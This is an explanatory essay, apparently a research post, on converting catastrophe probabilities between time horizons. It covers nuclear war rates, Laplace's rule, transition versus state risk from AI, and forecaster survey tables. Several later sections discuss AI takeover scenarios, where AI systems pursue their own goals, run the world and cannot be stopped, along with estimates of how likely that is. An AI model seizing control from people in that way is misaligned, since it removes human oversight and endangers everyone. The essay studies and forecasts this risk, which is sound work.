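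If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of no event by time T is 1/(1 + kT). This formula comes from research on why people and animals discount delayed rewards, such as stored food that a rival might steal. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits it to Sozou. With an average rate of 1% a year, the chance of an event is 50% over one century and 83% over five, whereas compounding a fixed 1% rate gives 63% and 99%. Over long periods, the average chance of avoiding an event depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate. *The discount rate is not zero* attributes this result to the economist Martin Weitzman. In the two-rate example, five centuries without an event would leave almost no probability on the 1.9% rate.

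### A nuclear war forecast compared with a coin toss

Luisa Rodriguez of the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019) averaged historical evidence, expert surveys and forecasts to get about a 1.1% chance of nuclear war each year. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) compounded an earlier version of this figure, 1.17%, over a 75-year life to get a chance of nearly 60%. Readers objected that the years are not independent, but according to an addendum, dependence would not make the total smaller and could make it larger.

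Uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the total risk, because a run of peaceful years makes further peaceful years more likely. Dependence between years could instead raise the total if each peaceful year made the next more dangerous, perhaps because arsenals kept growing.

Compounding an annual forecast assumes that the rate is known, so years without a nuclear war would not change it, just as a run of heads does not change the odds on a coin known to be fair. Forecasters don't treat nuclear war that way, and someone who says 1% a year today might well give a lower figure after fifty years without one.

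An exchangeable model allows for this learning. The probability it gives a sequence of years depends only on how many had a war, not on their order. In practice, the modeller chooses a probability distribution over possible annual rates, assumes that one of them is the true rate for every year, and updates the distribution as years pass. An independent model treats the rate as known with certainty, so there is no distribution to update.

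If the probability of nuclear war in the first year is 5%, the independent model gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for a century. An exchangeable model with the same first-year probability and a wide spread of possible annual rates can give a 17% chance. The 5% figure is deliberately high to make the difference visible. With more realistic inputs, the chance of war over a century is 76% in an independent model and 57% in an exchangeable one.

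In an extreme case, the world may not be vulnerable to a hazard at all. If there is a 30% chance that it is vulnerable, the cumulative probability cannot exceed 30%, however long the period.

The same reasoning changes the Marginal Revolution figure. Rodriguez's 1.1% appears to be the average of four annual figures: 1.4% from the historical record, 0.39% from the 2008 conference survey, 2.21% from a survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, and 0.40% from superforecasters. Compounding 1.1% over 75 years gives 56%. If the four figures are instead treated as equally likely annual rates, compounding each one over 75 years and averaging the results gives just under 50%.

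Rodriguez acknowledged that formal Bayesian updating would have been better than a simple average, and that the annual figures wrongly assumed that years are independent. One commenter suggested using the geometric mean instead, which would give about 0.83%, and another preferred averaging log odds. Once a forecaster has assigned probabilities to the possible annual rates, however, the chance of war next year is the arithmetic mean of those rates, weighted by their probabilities. The commenters' methods may be better for pooling several people's opinions.

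The choice of inputs matters more here than the choice of average. The Lugar survey covered any nuclear attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that 79% of the survey's respondents thought terrorists would be responsible. Counting only the remaining 21% would cut the survey's annual rate from 2.21% to about 0.46%, and the average of the four rates to about 0.66%. Even plain compounding of that average would then give 39% over 75 years.

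### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace provided the simplest exchangeable model in the 18th century, when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. His rule starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n years, the chance of an event next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If there have been no events, this is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one event in the next T years is

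T/(n + T + 1).

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and counts 66 years without a nuclear war. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/68, or 1.5%, chance of one in the next year. Over the 85-year life that Hellman assumes for a child born today, the rule gives 85/152, or 56%. Compounding 1.5% as if it were a known annual rate gives 72%.

The rule's estimate depends on which years and events are included. If the record starts in 1945 and includes the American bombing of Japan, it contains one nuclear war in the 74 years to 2019, and the rule gives 2/76, or 2.6% a year. Rodriguez points out that in 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had no reason to fear retaliation, which makes that year a poor guide to the present.

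Laplace's starting assumption is also hard to defend for rare disasters, because it gives only a 1% probability to annual rates below 1%. Barrett and colleagues use the same assumption to estimate how likely leaders are to launch missiles in response to a serious false alarm. They know of only one alarm that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. It occurred after Norway launched a scientific rocket in 1995. One alarm without a launch would give a 1 in 3 chance of launch at the next. Barrett and colleagues warn that such methods are better for finding a range than a best estimate.

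Hellman uses near misses to argue that the risk of nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year. He concludes that war is more likely than not over 85 years, and compounding 1% does give 57%. Because the 1% is an order-of-magnitude estimate, 57% could be too high, depending on whether 1% is the average of the possible rates or the middle one. By Jensen's inequality, compounding the average rate overstates the risk. If 0.3%, 1% and 3% are equally likely, for example, the average is 1.4%, which compounds to 71%. The correct answer is 57%, found by compounding each rate separately and averaging the results, and compounding the middle rate gives the same figure. The two won't match for every distribution, but the example shows that Hellman could be uncertain about the annual rate and still be right that war is more likely than not.

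### How stable the underlying rate has to be

An exchangeable model gives a peaceful 1975 the same weight as a peaceful 2025 when estimating the risk in 2030. This is doubtful for nuclear war, because leaders, alliances and the number of nuclear states have all changed. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk over 66 years, though it was only 0.13% of that time. He still uses one constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come. That is a reasonable way to handle unpredictable crises, but it doesn't determine the long-run rate.

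Uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the total more when each rate persists for longer. In the example with 0.1% and 1.9%, the chance of war over a century is 47% if one rate applies throughout, 55% if the rate is redrawn at random halfway through, and 63% if it is redrawn every year. The last figure is exactly what compounding the average rate gives, because a peaceful year then provides no information about the next.

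Barrett and colleagues' results show the difference this can make. Their model of war between the United States and Russia caused by a false alarm gives an annual probability with a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. A gamma distribution with a mean of 2% and a shape parameter of 0.5 roughly matches these figures. If the true rate is a single draw from that distribution, the chance of such a war over 75 years is

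1 − (1 + 0.04 × 75)^(−1/2) = 50%.

Compounding the 2% mean gives 78%. The right figure for the model probably lies between the two, because some of its spread is year-to-year variation. For example, the model draws the annual number of serious false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, when four years had none and three had two. Such variation would largely average out over a lifetime, but doubt about how leaders would respond to an alarm would not.

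Lowering the rate further because no such war has happened would count some of the evidence twice, since Barrett and colleagues' model already uses the absence of any launch to estimate how leaders would behave. They also calculate that 37 years without such a war is enough to reject an annual probability above 8% with 95% confidence, but that calculation relies on the same peaceful years.

Uncertainty about the annual rate matters little for a hazard such as asteroid impacts, which has a stable rate and a record far longer than the forecast period. At the other extreme, a risk concentrated in one technological transition has no steady annual rate for forecasters to learn about.

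### Medians and means across respondents

Surveys raise a related problem because they combine answers that imply different annual rates. If each respondent's rate is constant over time, a higher probability by 2100 means a higher annual rate, so converting every answer to a new time horizon preserves their order. The median of the converted answers is therefore the converted median, apart from a small difference when there are two middle answers to average, but converting the mean generally gives a different result from averaging the converted answers.

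The eight estimates of total risk in the annualised copy of Aird's database have a median of 0.19% a year. This converts to 17.6% per century, which is also the median of the eight century figures. Their mean of 0.22% a year converts to 19.9% per century, but the mean of the century figures is 18.2%.

A few extreme answers can make the discrepancy much larger. The 2019 Metaculus forecasts in the same database have a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, which could come from a group where 92 of 100 people answered 1% and the other eight answered 88.5%. Annualising each answer over 80 years and averaging the results gives 0.22% a year. Converting that average back to 80 years gives 16.5%, about twice the original mean, while the same conversions leave the median at 1%. Anyone who wants a mean for a new horizon therefore has to convert the individual answers before averaging them.

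The choice between median and mean can matter more than any of these conversions. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* still had a community forecast of 1%, with a displayed range of 0.1% to 8%. will_aldred's question about extinction within five years of AGI had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2% among 70 forecasters. Nine people answering 95% and 61 answering 1% would produce the same median and nearly the same mean.

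## Risk that comes with an AI transition instead of accruing yearly

The conversions so far all assume that risk accumulates year after year. Many people who worry about AI instead expect most of the danger to come when someone first builds systems more capable than people, and little to remain afterwards if that goes well. If they are right, spreading a century's risk evenly over its years can give a badly wrong estimate for the next ten.

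In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which Ord calls transition risks in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. A transition risk is the risk of passing from one condition to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that waiting adds to the risk from asteroids but does not in itself add to a transition risk. The danger begins when the transition does, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

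The same page infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because transition risks tend to be human-made and human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. This inference is hasty because human-made risks can also persist from year to year, as the risk of nuclear war has for decades and the risk of engineered pandemics could. In Ord's table, unaligned AI makes up 10 of the roughly 17 percentage points of total risk, so the inference depends almost entirely on whether AI is a transition risk.

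### Slopes and drops

Anders Sandberg drew both kinds of risk as survival curves in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, originally a small internal paper for the Future of Humanity Institute. A survival curve shows S(t), the chance that humanity is still alive at time t. If disasters strike at an average rate λ and each has a probability p of killing everyone, then

S(t) = exp(−pλt).

This is the constant-hazard formula again, with pλ as the hazard rate. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, it is a straight line, and the hazard rate sets its slope.

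On the same graph, a transition appears as a vertical drop. If it has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the curve falls to 90% of its previous height and then continues at the slope set by the remaining state risks. If the date is unknown, averaging over the possible dates turns the drop into a gentler decline of the same total size. The averaged curve can look much like that of a state risk, although in any one possible future the danger comes all at once.

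A drop of fixed size in one of Sandberg's curves leaves the curve at the same height in 2126 whether it comes in 2030 or 2090, provided the drop does not change the slope afterwards. But the same reduction in a state risk does more good by 2126 if it is made in 2030 than in 2090, because the lower rate applies for longer. Sandberg concluded that people should reduce state risks as early as possible, and might want to put off indefinitely any transition that would not reduce other risks. He did not put numbers on the curves because he thought nobody knew enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity.

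### Multiplying the chance of a transition by its danger

Let F(t) be the chance that the AI transition has happened by date t, and let q be the chance that it ends in catastrophe. In the simplest model, q is the same whenever the transition comes, any catastrophe follows at once, and AI poses no existential risk before or after. A catastrophe by date t then requires two things, a transition by that date and a bad result, so

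P(t) = q × F(t).

P(t) can't exceed q, however long the period, but the probability from a constant-hazard conversion approaches 100% as the period gets longer.

Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. At a constant rate, the risk is about 1% per decade. If instead the risk comes with a transition that is nearly certain to happen within the century and 70% likely within ten years, then q, the chance that the transition causes a catastrophe, is about 10%, and the risk in the first decade is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. For later decades, the table below assumes that a transition that hasn't happened by the start of a decade has a 70% chance of happening during it. The last column spreads Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war evenly over the century.

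| Decade | AI, constant rate | AI, single transition | Nuclear war, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05% | 7.0% | 0.01% |
| 2nd | 1.04% | 2.1% | 0.01% |
| 3rd | 1.03% | 0.63% | 0.01% |
| 4th | 1.02% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| 5th | 1.00% | 0.057% | 0.01% |
| 6th | 0.99% | 0.017% | 0.01% |
| 7th | 0.98% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| 8th to 10th together | 2.89% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| Whole century | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

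Over the whole century, the risk from AI is a hundred times the risk from nuclear war in both columns. In the first decade, it is about 105 times the nuclear risk at a constant rate and 700 times with a single transition. From the seventh decade on, the AI risk in the transition column is lower than the nuclear risk.

Converting a transition risk at a constant rate therefore gives the wrong figure whether the new horizon is shorter or longer. The century figure of 10% becomes 1% for the first decade instead of 7%, and the first-decade figure of 7% becomes 52% for the century instead of 10%.

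These probabilities are today's estimates, and they would change over time differently from the nuclear estimates in the previous section, where each peaceful year was evidence that the annual rate was low. For AI, the risk remaining after ten years without a catastrophe depends on whether the transition has happened. Almost all of the 10% risk remains if it hasn't, and none remains if it has happened safely. Someone who knew only that no catastrophe had occurred would have to average over the two cases, which puts the remaining risk at about 3.2%.

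People sometimes have a view about q but almost none about F(t). Suppose a transition has a 50% chance of disaster, and all anyone knows about its date is that it did not come in the last hundred years. Laplace's rule, applied to centuries instead of years, gives it a 1 in 3 chance of coming in the next century, which makes the risk for that century about 17%. The risk then falls very slowly. As judged today, the risk in a single century would still be about 0.01% a hundred centuries from now. Even someone certain that the danger ends with the transition could not name a date by which it will have ended.

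The best argument for asking about risk per transition instead of risk per century is that it lets people who disagree about when the transition will happen find out whether they also disagree about how dangerous it is. But a figure for q can't be compared with a figure for nuclear war without F(t).

### What shorter timelines change

Forecasts of F(t) changed a lot during 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer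 to the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Before this update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, and he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The evidence that influenced the group most was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

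If the transition is the arrival of AI better than top experts and q stays at 10%, these forecasts imply a risk of 3.5% to 6.5% by the end of 2027. A constant risk of 10% per century would give 0.12% over the same fourteen months. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 23% chance by the end of 2027, which would make the risk 2.3%. The November revision would therefore have multiplied the near-term risk by 1.5 to 2.8, with no change of opinion about how dangerous the transition is.

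The century figure hardly changes, because F(t) was already close to 100% by 2126 and has almost no room to rise. It would change for someone who had doubted that the transition would come at all. For example, an estimator who gave the transition a 50% chance this century and set q at 20% would get a total of 10%. If they became nearly certain that the transition would come this century, their total would double to about 20%.

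Other forecasters besides the XPT's have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected it to be slower, with AI company leaders the main exception. If forecasters also expected the transition too late, they understated the risk over the next few years much more than they understated the risk over the century.

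F(t) and q have to refer to the same event, but a published forecast may date a different one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everybody's death. Mowshowitz puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return that year. If catastrophe follows the forecast event two years later, a 50% chance of that event by the end of 2027 should be used to calculate the risk by the end of 2029.

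The other is the condition on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the AI Futures Project had decided that all its forecasts would describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that its members had made different assumptions. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes the transition past 2027 should cut a 50% forecast to 35%. The danger may differ too, since a deliberately slowed transition is presumably safer than a rushed one.

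The simple model fails in that last case, because q then depends on when and how the transition happens. The general version multiplies the chance that the transition comes in each year by the value of q for that year, then adds up the results for all years to date t. As an illustration, McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of AI safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those guesses, AI that arrives in 2041 carries a 31% risk, and AI that arrives in 2027 carries 45%. In this version, arrival fourteen years earlier also adds fourteen points to the century figure.

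The guess of one point a year could be far off. McAleese notes that safety research may become more useful as the transition approaches, because researchers will know more about the kind of system they need to make safe, so much of the benefit of a long wait would come in its last few years. McAleese and Sandberg both mention a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates during a delay and makes the eventual transition more abrupt, which would make later transitions more dangerous.

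Whether delay is worth it depends on the slope of the survival curve as well as the size of the drop. McAleese compares the one percentage point gained by a year's delay with the natural existential risk that the extra year would add, which is 0.0001% on Ord's figures. The gap is smaller if human-made state risks are included, since all the risks in Ord's total other than unaligned AI come to about 6.7% per century, or 0.07% a year. Delay would still reduce total risk if it lowered q by one point a year, but it would increase total risk if safety research lowered q by only 0.05 points a year and safe AI would remove the other risks.

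### Christiano's three-year warning

In November 2026, Christiano, a new board member of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the warning without a probability. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes more of the lecture, including Christiano's estimate that the chance of a takeover in those three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and make the real figure lower.

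He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did. The figure is therefore an estimate of the risk of disempowerment, and extinction accounts for only part of it.

The press shortened the horizon within a week. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, gives the 50% chance a horizon of "the next year or so", although the sentence from Christiano that follows includes no time period. At a constant rate, 50% over three years is 21% a year, so the shorter horizon more than doubles the implied annual risk. Wilkins also quotes a 20% chance, over one year, that AI misalignment stops a person from living normally, which includes "collateral damage" as well as death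 and enslavement.

A few days later, Christiano said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of the takeover itself over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, compares this with the three-year warning. The 10% is more compatible with the coin flip than it seems, because only the 10% allows for precautions. Christiano put the one-year risk at significantly more than 10% if developers move at full speed.

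Extending these figures at a constant rate would be a mistake. It would turn a 50% risk over three years into a 90% risk over ten, which Christiano did not say and which doesn't follow if most of the danger belongs to a single transition. On the simple model, the three-year figure does set a lower limit on q. Since F(t) can't be more than 100%, a 50% risk within three years means that a transition at full speed must be at least 50% likely to end in takeover.

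In the interview, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Dividing "significantly more than 10%" by a third puts q significantly above 30%, which is compatible with the lower limit of 50%. Using 10% instead gives 30%, which is too low for a full-speed transition because the 10% allows for a slowdown while the one in three assumes there isn't one. Both calculations assume that only superintelligence could take over. If weaker systems could do it too, the danger from superintelligence itself would be smaller.

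In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20%. Shorter timelines alone can't turn 20% over all time into 50% over three years, because an earlier transition only changes when the risk occurs. Unless he thought in 2023 that powerful AI might well never arrive, either he now considers the transition more dangerous or the condition of full speed accounts for much of the difference, and quite possibly both are true.

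### Danger that stays or builds up

Nuclear weapons are the obvious objection to treating AI as a one-time risk. Their invention was also a transition, but the danger did not end once the first countries had built them. It has lasted for eight decades, rising and falling with arsenals and politics. AI risk could persist in the same way, because other companies and governments would build their own superhuman systems after the first ones, and each new system could fail or fall into the wrong hands.

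McAleese answers that safe superintelligent AI would pose no danger itself and could prevent every other existential risk. The survival curve would be flat after the transition, because either the catastrophe would already have happened or nothing could cause one. This assumes a lot about who controls the AI. A single safe system with far more power than anything else might be able to stop all its rivals, if the people in charge of it wanted that. If hostile governments controlled several comparable systems, the situation would be much more like the nuclear case.

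A more modest defence is that civilisation might find technologies and institutions that keep existential risk very low. Sceptics ask why the risk would not settle at a level that still matters, say 1% per century. People who hold the transition view can accept that it might. The "time of perils" debate is about whether humanity could then expect a very long future, but for the coming century the difference is small. A leftover risk of 1% is a tenth of the 10% drop, although it is still ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

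Part of this dispute is about timescale. A transition that takes ten years exposes people to danger throughout, so they face something very like a state risk, and finishing sooner could make the transition safer. Over several thousand years, the whole nuclear age could look like one transition, if people eventually get rid of the weapons or learn to survive their use.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, raises a different challenge by arguing that AI might cause an existential catastrophe without any decisive moment. Under the paper's decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor, and to the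 steady build-up of nuclear arsenals.

The paper describes an imaginary 2040. Fabricated images and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to help design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. For example, increased surveillance provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance. The world might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it unable to withstand a shock that it once could have.

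This shows that a gradual route to catastrophe is coherent, and it identifies mechanisms that people can watch for. It does not show how likely the route is. Kasirzadeh gives no probability, and the time axis on the paper's graph of the two hypotheses has no units. The last step, permanent collapse, is the hardest to judge. Societies have often lost institutions and large parts of their economies and later recovered. Kasirzadeh's graph allows for partial recoveries before the final collapse, but the argument depends on that collapse being permanent.

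Kasirzadeh's distinction also doesn't exactly match the one between state and transition risks, because how suddenly a disaster unfolds is separate from when it is likely to happen. An asteroid impact is abrupt, but the risk of one is a state risk. The transition to superhuman AI could start a loss of human control that takes decades to complete. On timing, the accumulative hypothesis adds a hazard rate that rises as the damage mounts.

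### The hazard curve under each view

Each view implies a different hazard curve, meaning a graph of the hazard rate against time. If AI is a single transition with a known date, the curve is zero everywhere except for a spike on that date. An uncertain date spreads the spike out, and the hazard rate becomes

h(t) = q × f(t) / (1 − q × F(t)),

where f(t) is the chance per year that the transition comes at time t. With q at 10% and a 70% chance of a transition in each decade that begins without one, the rate starts at 1.2% a year. Ten years later, for someone who knows only that no catastrophe has happened, it is 0.39%.

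If AI danger persists as nuclear danger has, the curve is zero until advanced AI arrives and then level. If the danger accumulates, the curve slopes upwards. A mixed model has a spike at the transition and a level stretch after it. For a transition at time s, the cumulative risk at any later time t is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − q) × exp(−λ(t − s)),

where λ is the hazard rate that remains once the transition is over. Setting λ to zero gives back the single transition, and setting q to zero gives a purely persistent danger. When s is uncertain, the formula has to be averaged over the possible dates.

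The next table compares five such curves, each adjusted so that the total risk over a century is 10%. The curves that require AI to arrive first use the same chance of arrival as before. The accumulating hazard starts at zero today and rises linearly. In the mixed model, q is 5%.

| View of AI risk | Hazard rate over time | 1st decade | 2nd decade | 10th decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant from today | Level at 0.105% a year | 1.05% | 1.04% | 0.95% |
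| Single transition | Spike when AI arrives, then zero | 7.0% | 2.1% | 0.0001% |
| Persistent | Zero until AI arrives, then 0.115% a year | 0.48% | 0.94% | 1.04% |
| Accumulating | Rises steadily from zero | 0.11% | 0.32% | 1.82% |
| Mixed | Spike when AI arrives, then 0.059% a year | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.53% |

Five people could all give AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, yet mean anything from 0.1% to 7% for the next ten. The mixed model seems the most reasonable of the five, since it's hard to be confident either that the danger ends with the transition or that the transition adds no danger of its own. But it also needs the most information. An estimator would have to state q, F(t) and the hazard rate after the transition, and published estimates seldom include all three.

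Holding the total at 10% isolates the effect of timing, but that total may not include the risk described by the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms build up to a collapse. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" in the sense of "a single decisive event". If Ord's 10% covers only such events, someone who takes the accumulative hypothesis seriously should add to the 10% instead of moving part of it to later decades.

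With the totals fixed at Ord's 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, AI is the larger existential risk over the next decade on all five curves. It is about 10 times as large if the danger accumulates and about 700 times as large if it comes in a single transition. In the tenth decade, AI is still a much larger risk on four of the curves, but on the single-transition curve nuclear war is about 70 times as likely as AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

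## What dated forecasts imply about when each risk falls

A single probability for the whole century is consistent with any of those hazard curves. Probabilities for several dates narrow the possibilities, because the difference between two of them is the probability that the catastrophe happens between those dates. The XPT asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100, so its answers imply a rough hazard curve for each risk.

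Let P₁ and P₂ be the cumulative probabilities by two dates n years apart. The chance of getting from the first date to the second without a disaster is (1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁), so the average annual probability between them is

p = 1 − ((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))^(1/n).

The superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, at 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050. Dividing the chance of no catastrophe by 2050 (0.9927) by the chance of none by 2030 (0.9999) gives 0.9928. Taking the twentieth root and subtracting it from 1 gives an annual probability of 0.036%, or 360 in a million, between 2030 and 2050. This is still a constant-hazard conversion, but it assumes a steady rate only within each interval.

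The next table applies the formula to the medians that Hadshar reports and, for the nuclear experts, to those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The first interval runs from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per million per year, 2023–30 | 2031–50 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | | | | |
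| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 13 | 360 | 280 |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 630 | 670 | 450 |
| Natural (non-human) causes, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 3.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 440 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 1,300 | 1,200 | 980 |
| **Extinction** | | | | | | |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.13 | 15 | 70 |
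| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1.3 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Natural (non-human) causes, superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 25 | 540 | 390 |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 25 | 50 | 86 |

The superforecasters' rate for nuclear catastrophe is nearly level until 2050 and then falls by a third. Their rate for AI catastrophe starts close to zero, rises about 29-fold after 2030, and drops a little after 2050.

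Nobody expects asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions to become more common after 2030, yet the implied rate of natural catastrophe roughly doubles. A twofold change elsewhere in the table may therefore be noise, though a 29-fold change is much harder to dismiss.

The nuclear rate also looks level partly because the intervals are long. In the XPT, 37 superforecasters forecast a smaller event, a single use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. Their median probability was 1.5% by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030, or about 0.75% a year for the first two years and 0.43% a year for the next six. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one team as split between people who spread the probability evenly and people who thought the period before the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous. The medians fit the second view. No such attack happened in those two years.

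### The ranking of AI and nuclear war at each date

Dividing the AI probability by the nuclear probability for the same date gives the following ratios.

| AI probability divided by nuclear probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extinction, experts | 1 | 9 | 5 |

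Which risk superforecasters consider more likely to cause human extinction depends on the date. They think nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to do so by 2030, but that AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100. They consider nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by all three forecast dates, for reasons related to death tolls.

In the expert rows, the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear experts, so part of each ratio may reflect a difference between the two professions. With that caveat, the ranking for catastrophe also reverses, with nuclear higher by 2030 and AI higher by 2050. Cumulative ratios show such a change slowly because they include the early years. From 2031 to 2050 alone, the experts' rate for AI catastrophe is nearly twice their rate for nuclear catastrophe.

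### Where the forecasts do not fit a single transition

If AI were a one-time transition risk, its hazard rate would rise as the likely date of the transition approached and fall afterwards. The AI experts' rates follow this pattern for both outcomes, peaking between 2031 and 2050.

The superforecasters' rates fit a transition less well. Their rate for extinction by AI rises almost fivefold after 2050. That could still fit a transition late in the century, since forecasts that stop at 2100 can't show a later peak. Their rate for AI catastrophe falls after 2050, but among the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers it rises slightly, from 230 to 275 in a million, so the fall is not good evidence of a peak.

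The nuclear figures are harder to explain. The superforecasters' rate for extinction through nuclear weapons rises about tenfold from the first interval to the last, while their rate for nuclear catastrophe falls. Taken literally, these rates imply that a nuclear catastrophe after 2050 is about 14 times as likely to end in extinction as one before 2031. Superforecasters did expect more warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the experts did, and some may have imagined worse wars later in the century, but a fourteenfold difference still seems too large. The medians of 0.001% and 0.01% look as if forecasters chose them by adding or removing a zero, and the same habit could have inflated the rise in AI extinction risk. However, the natural extinction rate stays almost flat even though that risk is smaller still by 2100, which is evidence against this explanation. The catastrophe figures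 are probably the better guide to timing, if only because people have more practice with probabilities of that size.

A later project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, gives clearer evidence that some sceptics expect the danger from AI to come late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

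The concerned group's forecasts imply a risk of 0.29% a year over the 77 years to 2100 and 0.03% a year over the following 923 years. The sceptics' implied rate rises from 0.0016% to 0.04%, so after 2100 it is close to the concerned group's and slightly higher. Part of that rise comes from the thousand-year question's wider definition, which also counted AI disasters that halve the population and greatly reduce wellbeing. Doubt about AI's capabilities explains little of the gap before 2100, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

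### What three medians cannot show

The median forecasts for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people, so the difference between them may not match any forecaster's own estimate of the risk between those dates. Suppose three forecasters put the risk by 2030 at 0.1%, 1% and 2%, and the risk by 2050 at 5%, 1.5% and 2.5%, respectively. The medians are 1% and 2.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. But the forecasters' own increases are 4.9, 0.5 and 0.5 points, with a median of 0.5. Calculating each person's increase before taking the median avoids this problem, but it requires the individual answers.

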